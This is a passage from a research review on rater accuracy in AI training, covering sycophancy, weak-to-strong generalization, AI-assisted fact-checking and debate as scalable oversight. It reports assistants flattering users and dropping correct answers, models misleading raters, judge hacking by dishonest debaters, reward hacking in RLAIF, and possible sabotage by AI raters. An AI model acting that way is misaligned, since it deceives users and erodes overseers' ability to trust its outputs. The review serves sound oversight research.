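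In a reply included in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team defends the design by saying that many companies also shorten texts in training and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The critics answer that the team never mentioned these choices in the paper and presented its setup as standard practice.

Nobody has rerun the human part of the study, so its false acceptance rates have not been checked. They are best read as showing what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who cannot see the evidence. Lay raters are in a similar position when they judge answers to specialist questions that they cannot look up. But the study is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the judge and the assistant both have the information they need. In a side experiment, Wen and colleagues found that rewarding actual correctness improved accuracy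 and produced a model that misled raters far less often.

### Sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behavior in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

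To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

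A second test used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive one that agreed with the user. Five workers judged each pair. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The workers hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes, and some were probably persuaded by the false answer.

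The reward model behind Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each falsehood from 4,096 candidates using a related reward model. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so rated approval was not the only cause.

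More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than it first appeared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta checked whether preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In data from the same Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

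The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who do this encourage more sycophancy than independent raters because they are more likely to share the mistake in the prompt. The difference is consistent with that conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

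In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

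ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the problem was not a shortage of ratings. A small trial didn't reveal the problem either, because users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. The incident doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation was an early assessment. Those ratings were also closer to preference labels than to correctness labels.

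### Models that outperform their supervisors

A model doesn't always copy its supervisors' mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels ends up more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. The strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so imperfect labels may be enough to train it to apply that knowledge to the intended task.

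Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on true ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. A negative figure means the strong model did worse than the weak model.

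The results vary widely by task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used GPT-2 as the weak supervisor on three sets of questions. An established method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions, 27% on questions about everyday situations and −11% on yes-or-no reading questions. The researchers raised these figures to 65%, 35% and 15% by estimating which questions the strong model could already answer and using its own answers there instead of the weak labels.

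The approach can also fail. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the basic method often produced a strong model worse than its supervisors when the training and test data differed. They got much better results by learning which of several weak supervisors to trust. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression problems, briefly training a strong model on biased weak labels does not generally lead to the true answer, even with unlimited data.

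In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But the agents could have their predictions scored against the true labels as often as they liked, which a developer who has only lay labels cannot do.

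One of the agents' methods works somewhat like Dawid and Skene's, but starts from the strong model's own judgments. It recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's judgments.

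These experiments used small models as the weak supervisors, and people may make different mistakes. A small model's errors may have no clear pattern for a larger model to learn. Popular misconceptions appear throughout the text that language models are trained on, so a strong model can probably predict them well. If so, it might learn to give the answer people believe instead of the true one.

A developer could also leave raters out and have the model supply the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this and compares it with training on crowd labels. The model first labels all the examples, and a program changes labels that contradict each other. The procedure then splits the examples into groups. The model trains on all the groups but one and relabels the one left out, and this repeats until every group has new labels. The procedure favors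 labels that are logically consistent and can be predicted from one another.

Such labels avoid raters' fatigue and their preference for smooth wording. But false beliefs can also be consistent with one another, so the developer still needs some verified answers to check the result. The earlier methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned by hand included a simple version of unsupervised elicitation. Most of these methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap.

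### Who supplies correctness labels now

Automatic checks can supply correctness labels in mathematics and programming, and Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely about style. But the reliability of automatic labels depends on how thorough the check is. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues used a fully automatic programming reward, but its two simple tests were not enough to establish that a program worked.

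For factual claims about the world, developers can use an AI rater that searches for sources, like the one that outperformed a lay majority in Jain and colleagues' study. Specialists can then focus on checking the AI rater, so a small amount of human work can support many assessments. In a study of sycophancy, for example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues and a panel of five experts labelled 398 examples to test an AI grader, which matched their verdicts about 92% of the time. The grader then assessed 41,783 conversations, including whether users' claims were valid.

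AI raters can also bring back the problems that developers hoped to avoid. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an AI judge scoring instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model on its scores. The model wrongly agreed with users more often than one trained with instructions that played these values down, by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random made wrongful agreement more common in some cases and less common in others.

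Companies reveal little about the mix they use. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, but did not say who or what judges correctness. It also trains models on ideal answers written by people or existing models.

Ordinary people's ratings are still useful in this process, mainly as evidence of what people like. OpenAI tests new models on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers and how they use the product. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination (making up facts) or deception, even when test users respond well to the model.

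## Helping lay raters judge claims beyond their knowledge

Lay raters who cannot judge a claim alone may be able to judge it with help, and much of the help researchers have tested comes from AI. Such help is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work their human supervisors could not judge alone. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the basic idea as turning hard problems into easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, a rater who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can check whether an assistant's answer matches a quotation from the package leaflet.

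*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists missing expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning. Giving raters the knowledge they lack may leave the other four in place, or even make a bias worse.

To test whether a method works, researchers need to know the correct answers to questions that raters can't answer themselves. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues tested it in 2022. Non-experts answer difficult questions with help from a capable but not fully trustworthy model. Experts give them no help, but provide the correct answers for comparison. The closer the non-experts' answers are to the experts', the better the method.

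Bowman's participants chatted with a language model and did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that this gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies a model that is right on 60% of the others will score 72% without noticing any of the model's mistakes. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, although they may have talked longer about harder questions. Copying in this way no longer beats the model alone once the model knows everything its raters know.

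Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 192 people from Prolific answered questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. The arguments made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the other experiment, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also received its advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Searching had improved lay ratings of news articles, but those raters did not start with an answer from a system they had been told was usually right.

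### Sending the doubtful claims to people

Jain's AI rater was more accurate overall than a lay majority, so Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which it was unsure. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

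With a cutoff of 0.62, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI rater was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the lay majority. Using the lay majority's verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was only about 1.6 points because the 10.8-point improvement applied to just 14.6% of the sentences.

In a later experiment, people also saw the AI rater's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence. The majority judgment was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Even perfect human raters could have raised it only to about 93.5%, because people never saw the sentences that the AI rater had misjudged with high confidence.

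Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The experiment with evidence was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. Individually, its raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, while practiced raters in a later round reached 74.1% unaided. In that later round, the combined system was 90.3% accurate when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new sentences.

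### Help that informs and help that misleads

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI rater's output, which could include:

- its search results,
- quotations selected from them as evidence,
- its reasoning about each claim in the sentence,
- its verdicts, and
- its confidence in the overall verdict.

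The last group saw two full sets of output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The figures below show how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI rater was right | Where the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
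| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. It shows strong over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's verdict when the verdict is wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and much worse when it was wrong.

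Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share q of the sentences, and its help adds g points to raters' accuracy on those and takes away h points on the others, the overall change is

q·g − (1 − q)·h

Here q is 0.605, g is about 14.7 and h is about 16.5, so the gain is about 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. If raters reacted the same way to the other 1,638 sentences, where the AI was right about 92% of the time, they would gain about 12 points. But the developer doesn't need people's verdicts on those sentences, because the AI's verdicts are more accurate. Showing raters the AI's verdicts and explanations is therefore riskier when they receive only the doubtful sentences.

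Raters did not over-rely significantly on the AI's overall verdict when they saw it alone. They did when it came with a confidence score or with reasoning and evidence, probably because these gave them more reason to trust it. The confidence score misled raters even though it was never above 62% on these sentences and even though the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

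Search results and evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. A good quotation can still help raters when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who don't see the conclusion have to read the quotation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups showing evidence without the AI's conclusion with other remedies that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. The other main group of remedies tries to show people how reliable the AI is, through explanations or statements of certainty, and Jain's results suggest that this can backfire.

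Another user study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), supports the same conclusion. People checked AI-generated answers against a PDF document, and some also saw either an AI explanation or passages retrieved from the document. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy overall. But people who saw the explanations trusted the AI more and missed more of its errors, while people who saw the passages accepted fewer answers and tended to reject some they should have accepted.

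Jain's evidence helped raters less as they gained practice. Unaided individuals' accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the third. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, including its confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practiced raters may have been finding most of the evidence themselves, so they gained less when the AI was right, but a convincing wrong verdict could still mislead them. A developer who chose a form of help after a short trial could therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

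### Debates before lay judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. The method is meant to protect judges from one-sided persuasion. Irving and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, assumed that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that each debater can keep focusing on a specific flaw in the other's argument until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to judge. A dispute about whether a drug is safe might narrow to whether a trial had 40 patients or 400.

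Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer to a judge who can ask questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right 50% of the time. This is a low baseline, because a real assistant is usually right much more often. A judge who always trusted GPT-4 in Recchia's study would have been right 75% of the time.

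In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. Human judges did better than AI judges, though the models of that time were much weaker than today's. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments from this period generally found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and human consultants often caused errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. But when the story is hidden, debaters can help simply by quoting what the judge needs to see. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding.

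*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example, that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o supplied arguments with references over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions in each round. The researchers analyzed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

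Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With debate, skeptics improved as much as mainstream judges did, from 62.0% to 69.0%. Skeptics also improved with consultancy, and the difference between the two methods was not significant for them. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy. When a consultant argued against a correct answer they had given, only 39.5% of them kept it.

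Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy. Because each judge took part in several sessions, the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different judges would have.

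Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided that problem by having each participant judge only one dispute. They recruited about 690 people on Prolific and kept 507, divided among five conditions. The disputes concerned ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one dispute, participants chose between a statement that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and a statement that it had only funded exploratory research. Participants chose a statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, without looking anything up. About half the people in each condition began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

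| Procedure | Sample | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Chance accuracy was 50% throughout. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but only 23 people changed their minds, 19 towards the right answer and four away from it. The 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have ended up no better than chance. Their initial accuracy was also unusually low, which left more mistakes to correct. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below chance. Consultancy did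 not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers formed the groups of three afterwards, from people in three conditions who had read the same debate but did not meet to vote. After reading the debate, individuals in those conditions were right about 59% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Giving confident judges more weight raised the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47 out of 72, so the study gives little evidence that weighting works better than a plain majority.

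Raters' confidence still helped predict their accuracy. Among people who had read a debate in the standard or group-discussion condition, those at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. A developer could keep only these labels, but they made up 27.6% of the total. In Draws's study, however, confident workers were less accurate than others, so the developer would need to check how confidence relates to accuracy on each new task. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

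The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. They also required the debaters to argue consistently from the general belief, so the dishonest side sometimes had to deny that a well-known technology existed. An assistant defending a subtle mistake would not have that restriction.

Neither Rahman's study nor Carro's included a group that spent the same time searching for evidence. Jain's raters could search, and showing them two opposing AI arguments did not improve their accuracy. This could mean that debate helps mainly when people can't find the information elsewhere. But Jain and colleagues had not trained their AI to argue both sides, and raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

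### Errors that a persuasive system can exploit

In Carro's study, the researchers assigned the statements that debaters argued for. An assistant in training, however, can learn which false answers its judges accept, a problem researchers call judge hacking. AISI's agenda describes early experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

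Theorists have tried to design rules that prevent dishonest debaters from winning. Some have proved that an honest debater can succeed with modest computation against a dishonest one with far more. But a judge still decides who wins. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy.

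Diversity among judges could reduce the number of false answers a jury accepts. Suppose an assistant can choose among 1,000 false answers, and each judge would accept 100 of them. If the judges' weaknesses are unrelated, a majority of three judges would accept about 28 false answers, and a majority of nine would accept about one. If all the judges accept the same 100 answers, a jury of any size would accept all 100. Even one may be a problem if training continues long enough for the assistant to find it. Evaluations of a jury should therefore consider the false answers it would still accept, as well as its average accuracy.

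The evidence so far comes mostly from AI juries. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three drawn from five leading small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven.

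Diversity did matter when the AI judges discussed a case. In Carro's study, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model showed no significant change (50.9% to 48.1%). In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% compared with 8.6%). The pattern was reversed in the mixed panels (11.1% compared with 27.8%). The researchers had instructed the models to hold particular beliefs, and the mixed panels also differed in the demographic profiles assigned to the judges, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

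None of these studies tested a human jury against an assistant trained to persuade it. A diverse lay jury, like a politically balanced one, would not correct a misconception that nearly everyone holds, and its members may all lack the same specialist knowledge.

### How accurate a training signal has to be

Training can average out judges' random errors, but it needs more labels when judges are less accurate. To separate correct answers from incorrect ones equally well, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, like those who read Carro's debates, has to supply about 14 times as many labels as one who is right 75% of the time. Debates also take longer to judge. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, while Jain's unaided raters averaged about 2.4 minutes per rating.

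Errors that an assistant can learn to exploit are more serious, because labels that were accurate at first can become misleading during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in RLAIF, which resembles RLHF but uses an AI's judgments instead of people's. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a smaller Gemini model accepted its solutions. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

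When the judge saw only the solution, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided, and the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

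Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. To show that a judge's labels are safe to use, the developer needs to test the judge on answers from later stages of training as well as from the start.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this problem but left less room for useful detail. Hosking's experiments showed that lay raters also tend to prefer longer answers, so they might need similar protection. The critic experiment did not test whether human judges would stay reliable if a critic tried to exploit them in the same way.

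*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This condition would often hold when lay people judge specialist questions, since a current model is likely to have more relevant knowledge than they do. But the same knowledge could make a dishonest critic more persuasive.

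### What lay judges add to better AI raters

AI judges were more accurate than people in much of the debate research. In Rahman's study, AI judges given the profiles of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. AI judges without such profiles did about as well as people, at 69.8%. In Carro's study, the commercial models given no instructions about what to believe were right 79% to 96% of the time after debate. Debate improved people's accuracy more than that of most models, but people were still far less accurate afterward. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do against people on questions that are new to the models.

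Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Jain's method worked because it found sentences on which people were still more accurate than the AI.

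Such sets can be small and hard to find. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar method on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. Jain also led this project. More than 420 people from Prolific answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. After the researchers left out one source on which the model was almost always right, the model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly and the human majority 49.9%.

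Sending doubtful questions to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to reliably identify the questions to send to people.

When the model was unsure about a question, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was smaller and not significant, so people had not become much better at catching its mistakes.

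A third method split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure about. It improved accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not improve the detection of deception, perhaps because the parts were about the content of a conversation rather than whether an AI was acting deceptively. These gains come from a small set of difficult questions, and stronger models would probably leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

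Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved. People can express their preferences in situations that are new to an AI, although this is evidence about values, not facts. AI raters may share weaknesses with the models they judge, and a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. Lay people can help here even if they are no more accurate than the AI, as long as they make different mistakes.

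Jain's figures suggest that a developer could use those differences to have specialists check only the sentences on which the AI rater and a lay majority disagree. On sentences that the AI rater judged confidently, it was right about 92% of the time, and a lay majority about 82%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 23% of these sentences, and those disagreements would include about 82% of the AI's errors. Specialists would find fewer of the AI's errors if the same sentences misled both people and the AI.
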